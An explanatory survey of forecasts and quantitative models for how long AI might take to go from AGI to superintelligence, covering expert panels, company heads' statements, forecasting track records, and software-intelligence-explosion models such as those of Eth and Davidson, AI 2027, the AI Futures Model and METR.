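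By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected its report. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The eighth wave's question about AGI also depends on the panel's future opinion, but respondents answer it with a probability, so it does not have this flaw.

The post also objected that even the "slow progress" scenario assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher, which may have raised everyone's answers. The report's author replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

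### One forecaster with two end points

Few individuals have published a probability distribution for the interval itself. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and worked on *AI 2027*, did so in *My AI Opinions* in June 2026. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and estimates how long after AGI three other things will happen.

| Years from AGI until AI… | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
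|---|---|---|---|
| Is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Could advance technology by a century in one year, given labs and factories | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| Actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 | 10 | – |

The same person made the estimates in the first two rows, using the same starting point, so the rows show how much the choice of end point matters. A more demanding definition of superintelligence raises the median from four years to ten and the upper quartile from ten years to 50.

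Alexander's case for a short gap is that in many fields AI went from worse than a child to expert level within a few years, and that the distance from expert to genius is smaller. He also expects AI to speed up its own development, though he calls the pace one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking. His main reason for a longer gap in the second row is that technology advances through tinkering. If many people have to work with one generation of technology before anyone can invent the next, and each generation takes more than a year to spread, no amount of intelligence will produce a century of progress in a year. As a counterpoint, he notes that technology already advances many orders of magnitude faster than in 4000 BC.

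He mostly defers to the AI Futures Project's later forecasts rather than the shorter ones in *AI 2027*. The one-year takeoff in that scenario ran from a superhuman coder to ASI, so it cannot be compared directly with either of his medians.

### What company heads have implied

The heads of AI companies usually give a date for one milestone at a time. In April 2025, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Alexander summed up the position of Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI as "AGI in three years, superintelligence in five years". That implies a two-year interval, but Alexander was paraphrasing three people at once, and their own statements fit his summary loosely.

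- **Musk** wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. The gap is four years. The second threshold resembles Kurzweil's, since it concerns the total amount of machine intelligence, and enough copies of a human-level AI might meet it. The first date passed without an AI that beat the best people at everything.
- **Altman** wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which means about 2032 if "a few" is three. In October 2025 he said that OpenAI would have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. Together these suggest about four years from an automated researcher to superintelligence, but he made the two statements a year apart and may have changed his mind in between.
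- **Amodei** said in early 2025 that human-level systems "that surpass humans in every task" were on track to arrive within two to three years. This puts both ends of the interval into one phrase. If the first human-level AI surpasses people at everything, the interval is close to zero.
- **Demis Hassabis**, who runs Google DeepMind, expected AGI in five to ten years when he spoke in 2025. He requires it to have all the thinking abilities people have, including scientific invention. That forecast gives no date for superintelligence, but such a strict starting point would leave less of the journey to cover.

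These company heads see unreleased models and know what their companies plan to build. They also use such predictions to raise money, and none of them published a method or a range with the statements above.

### How well these groups have predicted AI so far

No one can score a forecast of the time from AGI to superintelligence until both have arrived. But forecasts of ordinary AI progress can be compared with what happened, and the results show which groups have underestimated or overestimated its pace.

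Epoch AI, working with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, scored 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. The AI Digest had recruited the forecasters mostly through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 is the level of human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
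| Real software faults repaired | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts were generally good, but the revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Even people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years underestimated how much customers would pay for it.

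Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress over about 18 months, up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company heads were slightly too optimistic, but their "in six months" was a good guide if read as six to 18 months.

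Todd had joined the LEAP panel and was one of its more optimistic members. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on the same set of very hard mathematics problems by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He explains that he had been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and had often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misjudged how scores rise, because the same progress that raises a score from 2% to 4% may raise a score of 10% to 20%, and he had expected about 12%.

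The largest error Todd found was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

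Some forecasts of a fast takeoff have also held up fairly well so far. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90% as quickly as in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion a year at that time.

This record counts against anyone whose long interval rests on AI progress being slow in general. It does not show that company heads should also be trusted on the interval, or that expert panels will again prove too slow, because all these results, like the experience of the surveyed researchers, come from a period when people directed the research. In Epoch AI's results, people who expected HLMI by 2030 also predicted the 2025 benchmarks no better than people who expected it later, so being right about the next year's scores did not depend on their long-range view.

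## 2024 to 2025: models of AI that improves its own software

Forecasting sites and expert panels give dates and the gaps between them, but don't explain what would happen between those dates. From 2024, several researchers tried to calculate the time from AGI to superintelligence by modeling the most likely cause of that transition, AI doing AI research. They concentrated on software (the algorithms, data and training methods that turn computing power into capable AI) because it can improve without new chips. In a "software intelligence explosion", AI progress keeps accelerating because AI improves its own software, with no extra chips.

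### A decade of progress in a year

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a widely read version of the argument in *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought automated researchers could probably compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He estimated that algorithms had been getting about three times as efficient each year (half an order of magnitude), a pace that multiplies effective compute by 100,000 over ten years. He expected this to produce a step as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or from a preschooler to a smart high-school pupil, starting from AI that already matched expert researchers.

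Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on the number of researchers. He estimated how much text the AI chips of 2027 could generate, assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens (word fragments) a minute, and got the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers. A leading AI company had a few hundred. He allowed for a great deal of duplicated and wasted work by assuming that roughly a million times the effort would make progress only ten times as fast. If speed rises as a fixed power of effort, that power is one-sixth, since $(10^6)^{1/6} = 10$.

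The assumption could still fail if something other than thinking limits progress, and Aschenbrenner considered computing power for experiments the most important candidate. He credited the best version of this objection to a friend, James Bradbury. Bradbury's argument was that tens of thousands of academics study machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the companies produce most frontier advances, presumably because the academics lack chips. Aschenbrenner replied that many academics work on the wrong problems and don't know the companies' unpublished methods. He also noted that Google DeepMind reputedly had far more computing power for experiments than OpenAI but was not far ahead.

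Those replies weaken the comparison, but they don't show how far extra thinking can improve the use of a fixed number of chips. Aschenbrenner relied on judgment for that. He found it hard to imagine that such researchers couldn't use the chips at least ten times as well.

He also gave a slower version, in which AI might speed up research 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27, 3 times in 2027–28, when it could do more than 90% of the work, and 10 times in 2028–29, leading to superintelligence. He thought robots might add a few years at most, because he saw robotics mainly as a problem of algorithms that AI researchers could solve.

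### When progress accelerates and when it fizzles

A huge new workforce gives progress one large push, but progress may not keep accelerating after that. Eth and Davidson (2025) reduced the question of whether it would to a single number in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for Forethought, a research organisation that has also modelled robots and factories.

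Their number, $r$, is how many times software doubles when the total research done on it doubles. Davidson had put it at about 1.25 in 2023. A "doubling" of software is any improvement that helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the same AI would. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and let $C$ be the total research done so far. The next doubling of software takes $1/r$ doublings of $C$, so $C$ has to grow by a factor of $m = 2^{1/r}$.

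That doubling takes $(m-1)C$ of new work. The one after it takes $(m-1)mC$, which is $m$ times as much. Meanwhile the better software has doubled the workforce. The doubling ratio, which is the length of one doubling divided by the length of the one before, is therefore

$$\frac{m}{2} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2}$$

At $r = 1$ the ratio is 1, and software improves exponentially at a steady rate. At $r = 2$ it is about 0.71, so each doubling takes 29% less time than the last. Below $r = 1$, each doubling takes longer than the one before, so progress slows. Yudkowsky's 1996 scenario, with a ratio of one half, would require an infinite $r$.

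Eth and Davidson suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling after full automation takes one month. Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, would then take the following times:

| $r$ | Doubling ratio | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |
| 4 | 0.59 | 2.5 months |

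The exact value of $r$ changes the answer by months when $r$ is above 1, but by years or decades when it is below 1. The table leaves out duplicated effort among researchers. Including it would bring all the rows closer to the one for $r = 1$.

Even a fizzle could start quickly. At $r = 0.7$, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year. Eth and Davidson think that is roughly as fast as the best AI systems were improving in early 2025 from better software and more hardware combined. But this progress would start from AI that could already do all AI research.

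### Estimating the returns from past research

Eth and Davidson estimated $r$ from the period when people did the research, by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Most of their figures come from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, computation needed for training | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), data needed | 1.6 |
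| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Programs that solve logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure, 4, shows how rough the method can be. It comes from dividing the 28% annual improvement in the typical algorithm for large problems by the roughly 7% annual growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States. Aschenbrenner reasoned similarly. He assumed that algorithms had improved a hundredfold in four years, while research effort at a leading company had grown perhaps tenfold. A hundredfold is two orders of magnitude and tenfold is one, so his figures imply an $r$ of about 2.

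Image recognition is probably the best guide to current AI, but estimates of $r$ for it range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raised the estimates by up to a factor of two for improvements that companies add after the main training run, and by perhaps another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. This gave an $r$ of about 1 to 4.

They then reduced the estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because the number of chips would stay fixed in a software intelligence explosion, whereas past researchers had more chips every year. They put the chance of an explosion under those conditions at 30 to 60%.

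A thousandfold gain would take 85 years if $r$ is 0.5 and a little over three months if $r$ is 2. Past data alone can't establish which to expect, because the adjustments are as large as the differences they are supposed to settle.

### Can AI researchers manage without more chips?

The largest adjustment concerns experiments. Eth and Davidson point out that more efficient algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small tests. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computation.

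But if a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the newest model, better algorithms may not increase the number of experiments researchers can run. Josephson writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI, that a central uncertainty for *AI 2027* is whether the most important improvements carry over from small models to large ones.

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can only partly replace each other. Let $L$ be research labour and $K$ be computing power, both set to 1 today and given equal weight:

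$$\text{pace of progress} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is negative, the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits the benefit of the other. With computing power fixed, the pace approaches $2^{-1/\rho}$ as labour grows without limit, which is 32 for $\rho = -0.2$. Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a cap of about 30 for this value, even with an unlimited supply of "superintelligent God-like AIs".

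The cap is very sensitive to $\rho$, rising from 4 at $\rho = -0.5$ to about 1,000 at $\rho = -0.1$. Forethought's version of the post quotes an objection from Epoch AI, which knew of no good estimate of $\rho$ for AI research but pointed out that such bottlenecks are common in other industries. A cap of 30 would still allow a decade of progress in four months, so it wouldn't refute Aschenbrenner. With a cap of 4, the same progress would take at least two and a half years.

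Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the relationship between research labour and computing power with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the basic version of their model, labour could readily replace computing power, but when they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two became complements. The ratio of chips to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit, which counts against a strongly negative $\rho$. That argument is weaker if the scarce input is large experiments rather than chips in general.

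Ho and Whitfill calculated the effect of a less severe bottleneck in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI. They gave computing power about two-thirds of the weight in research and labour the remaining third. Adding AI researchers without adding chips then contributes only a third as much as increasing both by the same proportion, which cuts the effective returns about threefold, to below 1.

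Ho and Whitfill propose settling the matter with experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. This would be better evidence than company histories, in which the numbers of staff and chips grew together.

### Training time and the limits of software

New models also take time to train. If a training run takes two months and each one lasts 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs will fit into 20 months:

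$$2 + 2(0.9) + 2(0.9)^2 + \dots = \frac{2}{1 - 0.9} = 20$$

At 75%, the total is eight months. Companies can shorten their training runs by using part of each efficiency gain to train faster, but this leaves less of the gain for making the AI more capable. Davidson estimated that going from full automation to strongly superhuman AI would take one to three times as long with retraining as without it.

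Software progress on a fixed set of chips must eventually stop, since the chips can run only a finite number of programs. Eth and Davidson compared AI with the brain to estimate how far away that limit might be. At $10^{15}$ operations per second, a person's brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations in 30 years of growing up and learning. The largest AI training runs in early 2025 used close to $10^{26}$, and Eth and Davidson expected the first AI able to automate AI research to need far more. If AI could learn as efficiently as people, its training could become at least a hundred times more efficient.

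Nobody knows how much further AI software could improve. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated the limit by asking various people how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the brain. Readers argued that their range was too narrow. Davidson agreed that the uncertainty was much larger than their simulation assumed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. The limits in other models differ by a factor of 100 million. Epoch AI's GATE sets the maximum at 10,000 times the efficiency of current software, while Davidson's 2023 model sets it at a trillion times.

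According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, before the paper came out Davidson gave a 50% chance that full automation of AI research would compress three years of normal AI progress into one. By his measure, that is a gain of three to four orders of magnitude in effective compute. It is much less than the decade of progress that Aschenbrenner considered probable.

Both forecasts estimate how fast software would improve, but neither estimates how much improvement separates human-level AI from superintelligence, so neither directly gives the time between the two.

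### The distance in human years

The April 2025 takeoff forecast for *AI 2027* estimates the time from a superhuman coder (SC) to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Kokotajlo and Lifland split this path into three steps and estimated how long each would take human researchers with no help from AI and no additional chips. They then divided each time by a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than with human researchers alone.

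| Step | Human-only time (80% range) | Progress multiplier, start to end | Median time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | 15% chance of none, otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

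In the second step, the multiplier rises smoothly from 25 to 250. Let $p$ be the progress made so far, counted in human-only years. When $p$ is 0 the multiplier is 25, when $p$ is 19 it is 250, and it grows by the same percentage for each year of progress in between. The calendar time is

$$\int_0^{19} \frac{dp}{25 \times 10^{p/19}} = \frac{19}{25} \times \frac{1 - \frac{1}{10}}{\ln 10} \approx 0.30 \text{ years}$$

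or about 3.6 months. At a constant multiplier of 25, the same step would take just over nine months. About three-quarters of the 3.6 months go on the first half of the progress, before the AI becomes much better at research.

The same calculation shortens the first step from four years of human-only work to a little under five months, or about four months once the chance of skipping the step is included. It gives about two months for the last step. The medians for the separate steps add up to nine or ten months, but the median for the whole process, which would take humans alone more than a century, is about 13 months. The total is higher because each step has a small chance of taking extremely long, which raises the overall median.

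### Where the numbers come from

To calculate the 19 years, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that ten years' worth of research at the 2025 pace would produce an AI as good as a company's median researcher, and that five more years of human-only research would produce a SAR. Total research would then have grown from 10 to 15 years' worth, a factor of 1.5.

Since they defined the gap from SAR to SIAR as twice as large as the gap from the median researcher to SAR, total research must grow by 1.5 twice more:

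$$15 \times 1.5^2 - 15 \approx 19$$

If the earlier gap lasted ten years instead of five, the answer would be $20 \times 2^2 - 20 = 60$ years. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that gap could last from one to 25 years. Putting those figures into the formula gives 2.3 and 394 years, close to their published range of 2.3 to 380. Nearly all the uncertainty in this step therefore comes from one guess about the length of an earlier gap that nobody has yet observed.

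The multipliers rest on weaker evidence. For the superhuman coder (SC), Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that coding would become about 100 times faster, then listed ways this might speed up research as a whole. Companies could concentrate their chips on the best project, run smaller experiments, lose fewer experiments to bugs, and test more at once. They multiplied their guesses for these effects to get 5.8, then lowered the result to 5, adding that it was "just a guess".

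The same method gave a speedup of 417 times for the SAR, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought was too high, so they turned to surveys. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median respondent expected to work at 60% of normal speed with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that researchers at leading AI companies would work at 40% of normal speed with a tenth of the computing power, and extrapolated that they would work at 22% with a thirtieth. Staff who work 30 times faster have only a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of their own time, so overall progress would be about 7 times as fast ($30 \times 0.22$).

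They then multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best researcher, and roughly halved the result because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. That gave 26. After adjustments, a separate survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies gave 24, and they settled on 25. The agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because both calculations include the same factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

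The 250 for a SIAR also came from that survey. The friends thought a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if everyone had the research taste of its best researcher rather than its median one. A SIAR is two such steps above a SAR, which makes progress about 10 times as fast ($3.25^2 \approx 10$). The 2,000 for ASI comes from the same reasoning, reduced to allow for diminishing returns.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which they considered unavoidable given how little evidence exists. They also acknowledged that the simulation treats the multipliers as certain and ignores growth in computing power. The first simplification makes the published ranges too narrow, even though they are already wide, and the second makes the forecast slower.

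The time is inversely proportional to the multipliers, so halving all of them would turn one year into about two. The AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with a new model in December 2025.

### A slower second opinion

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated the first two steps for the same project. Its median estimates were 0.55 years from SC to SAR and one year from SAR to SIAR, compared with 0.3 years for each in the main forecast. Only four forecasters answered the first question and three the second.

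FutureSearch thought people working without AI would need 11.5 years for the second step, fewer than the 19 in Kokotajlo and Lifland's main forecast. Since its calendar estimate was nevertheless longer, it must have expected much less help from AI. Dividing the human-only time by the calendar time gives an average speedup of roughly 12 times for FutureSearch and 64 times for Kokotajlo and Lifland.

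FutureSearch's *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) explains why its forecasters expected slower progress. Experiments can take weeks or months however clever the researchers are, and researchers must know a great deal about their organisation and the outside world. Companies might also prioritise consumer revenue over automating their own research, and a slower takeoff would give governments more time to intervene.

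FutureSearch was more confident than Kokotajlo and Lifland that the second step would not take long. Its range ended at 2.1 years, while their upper figure of 380 human-only years works out to about six years. A year later, in FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one of the forecasters moved their date for a superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031. The forecaster still considered the bottlenecks real but had begun to doubt that they would slow development much.

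### Objections to the multipliers

A common objection is that any part of research that AI can't speed up, such as gathering human data, would cap the multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI could also reduce the amount of work needed. An AI that chose experiments twice as valuable would double the rate of progress even if each experiment took as long as before. This is a good answer if research taste can improve far beyond the human range, which their higher multipliers also assume. Their evidence for that assumption is that the best researchers seem far better than the median, with no sign of levelling off near the top.

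Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, thought $r$ was probably near or below 1 after allowing for experiments and data. Even if it began above 1, they expected it to fall quickly, so an explosion would improve efficiency less than tenfold. They also argued that automating AI research would require such broad abilities that AI might automate most other work first.

Kokotajlo and Lifland answered that companies have strong reasons to automate their own research early and plenty of data to do it with, and that coding was already among the jobs most exposed to AI. Their figures imply an $r$ of about 4, while Davidson's latest estimate was 1.2.

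Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute that difference to how one measures progress. Davidson mostly measured how much less computation new algorithms need to match an old result. Progress may be far larger when measured by how much more computation the old algorithms would need to match a new result. For example, they say that Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, could study for billions of years without playing as well as the best chess programs. Davidson doubled his estimate of $r$ to allow for such gains, but they thought he should have raised it further.

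If the first doubling takes one month, a thousandfold gain takes 2.5 months with $r = 4$ and 6.3 months with $r = 1.2$, which is not a large difference. But $r$ has to fall as software approaches its limits, and it will drop below 1 much sooner if it starts at 1.2 than if it starts at 4.

### Two kinds of improvement

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that no single number can describe AI research. In models like Eth and Davidson's, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, so a large enough group of first-year students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Aschenbrenner avoided this problem by imagining 100 million copies of Radford.

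Tadepalli's model has separate returns for efficiency, which is how much research AI does per unit of computing power, and capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do. If AI becomes more efficient without learning new tasks, research is still limited by the tasks that only people can do. Learning new tasks gives the same chips more work to do, so AI has to become more efficient as well. An explosion therefore requires both returns to exceed 1.

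Using data on recent AI progress, Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). An explosion occurs in 49% of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

These results partly support both sides of the earlier dispute. Improving capability may well bring the high returns that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected, but those can't compensate for low returns on improving efficiency. The model also includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of chips for experiments or training could prevent some of the explosions it predicts.

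In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. Unlike I. J. Good, they don't think fully automating AI research would guarantee an explosion.

They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of general ability. By their calibration, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. A rough estimate based on engineers' reports is that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and is rising. A gain below 15% while people still do much of the research doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion later.

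Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI might improve rapidly at AI research without improving as much at other valuable work. In that case it could become a superintelligent AI researcher long before it became superintelligent in general. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated only about two months between the two, partly because they expected much of an AI's research skill to transfer to other fields.

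## December 2025 to August 2026: longer estimates, then shorter ones

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the forecasts behind *AI 2027* with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. One of the old forecasts had predicted when a superhuman coder (SC) would arrive, and another had estimated the takeoff, the time from there to superintelligence. In the new model, automated coding arrived years later and the median takeoff was slower. Over the next eight months, the forecasters reversed much of the delay in automated coding but little of the slowdown in takeoff.

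The one-year takeoff in *AI 2027* was only partly the result of a calculation. Eli Lifland explained in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that doubling or halving the speed of takeoff would have meant rewriting much of the story. The numerical forecast helped the team space out the milestones, but its main purpose was to explain their reasoning. With the new model, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo started with a calculation and then stated how far they disagreed with its result.

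### Three stages from coding to superintelligence

**Automating coding.** The simulation first estimates when an automated coder (AC) will arrive, using METR's "time horizon", the length of coding tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the same tasks take people. The forecasters guess how long a horizon an AC needs, then extrapolate the trend to find how much effective compute that would take. They allow for slower growth in chips and staff, and for AI's own help with research. They also expect each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last, because they think some future AI will beat people at tasks of any length, which means the horizon must eventually become infinite.

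The next stage, automating research taste, runs from an AC to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is when the AC arrives, and how quickly that taste improves. Further gains in coding matter less and less because the company runs short of computing power for experiments.

From the SAR onwards, AI does all the research, and the simulation continues until AI reaches superintelligence (ASI). This takes months in some runs. In others, progress stalls, and AI reaches ASI only after the company gets more computing power.

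### Why the median takeoff became slower

Takeoff is fast in this model if each doubling of the progress multiplier takes less time than the one before. The old forecast had worked out that ratio from a guess about one early gap, the time human researchers would need to get from an SC to a SAR. The new model derives it from three estimates:

- how much more valuable a top researcher's experiments are than a median researcher's
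- how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows
- how quickly new ideas become harder to find

The project attributes most of the slowdown to the second estimate, which it based on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various measures. AI Impacts had collected records of this kind for chess and Go. Such records are better evidence than a guess about a single gap, although research taste may not improve at the same pace as skill at other tasks.

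In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if research taste is the only thing that improves. In *AI 2027* each had taken about 30% less time. If the first doubling takes one unit of time and the ratio is $b$, ten doublings take

$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^9 = \frac{1 - b^{10}}{1 - b}$$

| Doubling ratio | Ten doublings, as a multiple of the first | Tenth doubling, as a multiple of the first | Total if the first takes two months |
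|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (*AI 2027*) | 3.2 | 0.04 | 6.5 months |
| 1.0 | 10 | 1 | 20 months |
| 1.2 (new median case) | 26 | 5.2 | 4.3 years |

Ten doublings make research about a thousand times faster. The increase in *AI 2027* was smaller, as its multiplier rose from 25 for a SAR to 2,000 for ASI, which is between six and seven doublings. Six doublings take 2.9 times as long as the first if each takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, and 9.9 times as long if each takes 1.2 times as long. The two cases therefore differ by a factor of about three and a half, compared with eight for ten doublings.

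The simulations also vary widely around the median. In 38% of them, doublings get shorter through better research taste alone. In 17%, they shorten at least as quickly as in *AI 2027*.

### What more chips do to the estimate

The figures in the table assume that the company gains no computing power, as the old takeoff forecast did throughout. The new model lets the supply of chips grow, which shortens takeoff at either ratio. This growth should make much more difference at 1.2, because a company can install many more new chips in four years than in six months.

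The results are consistent with this. Only 17% of simulations have a ratio as low as the old one, but 38% get from an SC to ASI as quickly as the old median. Growing computing power seemed to be the main cause, though the project looked into this only briefly. Chip growth also keeps many runs from stalling, so the new model gives less probability than the old one to very slow takeoffs as well as to very fast ones.

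The model still leaves out some ways AI could increase the supply of chips, such as designing better chips, running the factories that make them, or enlarging the whole economy. The project therefore thinks its model gives too little probability to takeoffs shorter than ten years.

### The starting date moved later too

With median settings, the date for an SC moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The project attributes about two of those five years to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point, and about one year each to three other changes: new settings (mostly for the time-horizon trend), slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and the inclusion of computing power for experiments.

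Much of the revision corrected mistakes. The old model had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software progress would stay twice as fast indefinitely, with no allowance for ideas getting harder to find. A bug had also exaggerated how much AI would help along the way. The project says these improvements to the model changed its forecasts more than new evidence about AI did.

Lifland already suspected in April 2025 that the old model had unknown faults, so his own median for an SC was 2030, later than the model's output. The forecasters' views therefore changed less than their calculations did.

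### What the forecasters believed

Lifland published his own probabilities for the time from an AC to ASI next to those from the model with his settings.

| Time from AC to ASI | Model | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Under 3 years | 43% | 60% |

The adjustment moves the median from more than three years to less than three. Linear interpolation between his two figures gives a median of about two years and four months. He raised the chance of a takeoff under three years mainly because of the missing effects on hardware and the economy, which take longer to build up than software gains but could matter within a year. He also thought companies with abundant AI labour would switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

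These figures also limit the first interval, from AGI to superintelligence. The project's version of AGI, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), should arrive after an AC and must arrive no later than ASI, so the time from TED-AI to ASI should be no longer than the time from an AC to ASI. On Lifland's figures, the first interval therefore has at least a 30% chance of lasting under a year and at least a 60% chance of lasting under three years.

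In January 2026 Lifland's median for an AC was about a year and a half later than the model's, while his median for TED-AI, the start of 2035, was about a year and a half earlier than the model's. His two medians were therefore roughly three years apart, compared with six in the model. Three years is still longer than his median estimate of the time from an AC to ASI, even though ASI comes after TED-AI. The two figures are consistent because the difference between two median dates need not equal the median time between the events.

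Kokotajlo adjusted the model in the same direction, moving some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. He called it the best existing model of the subject but trusted its takeoff estimates less than its dates. He expected little new evidence about takeoff in the following year, and thought arguments over how to model takeoff would matter more than better estimates of the inputs.

He questioned the model's tendency to pair an early start with a fast takeoff. Among simulations in which an SC arrives in 2027, 35% have doublings that shorten faster than in *AI 2027*, about twice the share among all simulations. The pattern arises partly because the forecasters assumed that if AI's coding improves quickly, its research taste will too. Kokotajlo suspected that a late start might bring an extremely fast takeoff, because vast amounts of computing power would have accumulated by then. Vinge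 had made much the same argument in the 1990s. If the argument is right, the model makes takeoff too slow in the simulations where AI takes longest to arrive.

### A simpler model from METR

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa of METR found it very complex, and in February 2026 he published an alternative with eight. He acknowledged that complex models can be more accurate, but said they are also harder to understand and more sensitive to their assumptions.

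His main example was the parameter that controls whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier. Changing it could move the arrival of an AC from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspected that nobody can determine the parameter's value, because the time horizon is too poorly defined. He recommended more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up the people who use it.

His own model does without the time horizon. Let $S$ be the efficiency of AI software, $C$ computing power, $L$ human research labour and $f$ the share of research tasks that AI can do. Software then improves at the rate

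$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}$$

People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, which gives the same factor of $1/(1-f)$ as in Davidson's model. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set how much extra labour and chips help, and a higher $\beta$ means progress gets harder more quickly. The automated share $f$ follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching 100% without reaching it.

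The median simulation reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032. If the curve is moderately steep, going from 50% to 99% automation takes about half a million times as much effective compute. Kwa assumed that software was becoming five times as efficient each year and computing power was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that pace, the increase takes about five years, which roughly explains the date.

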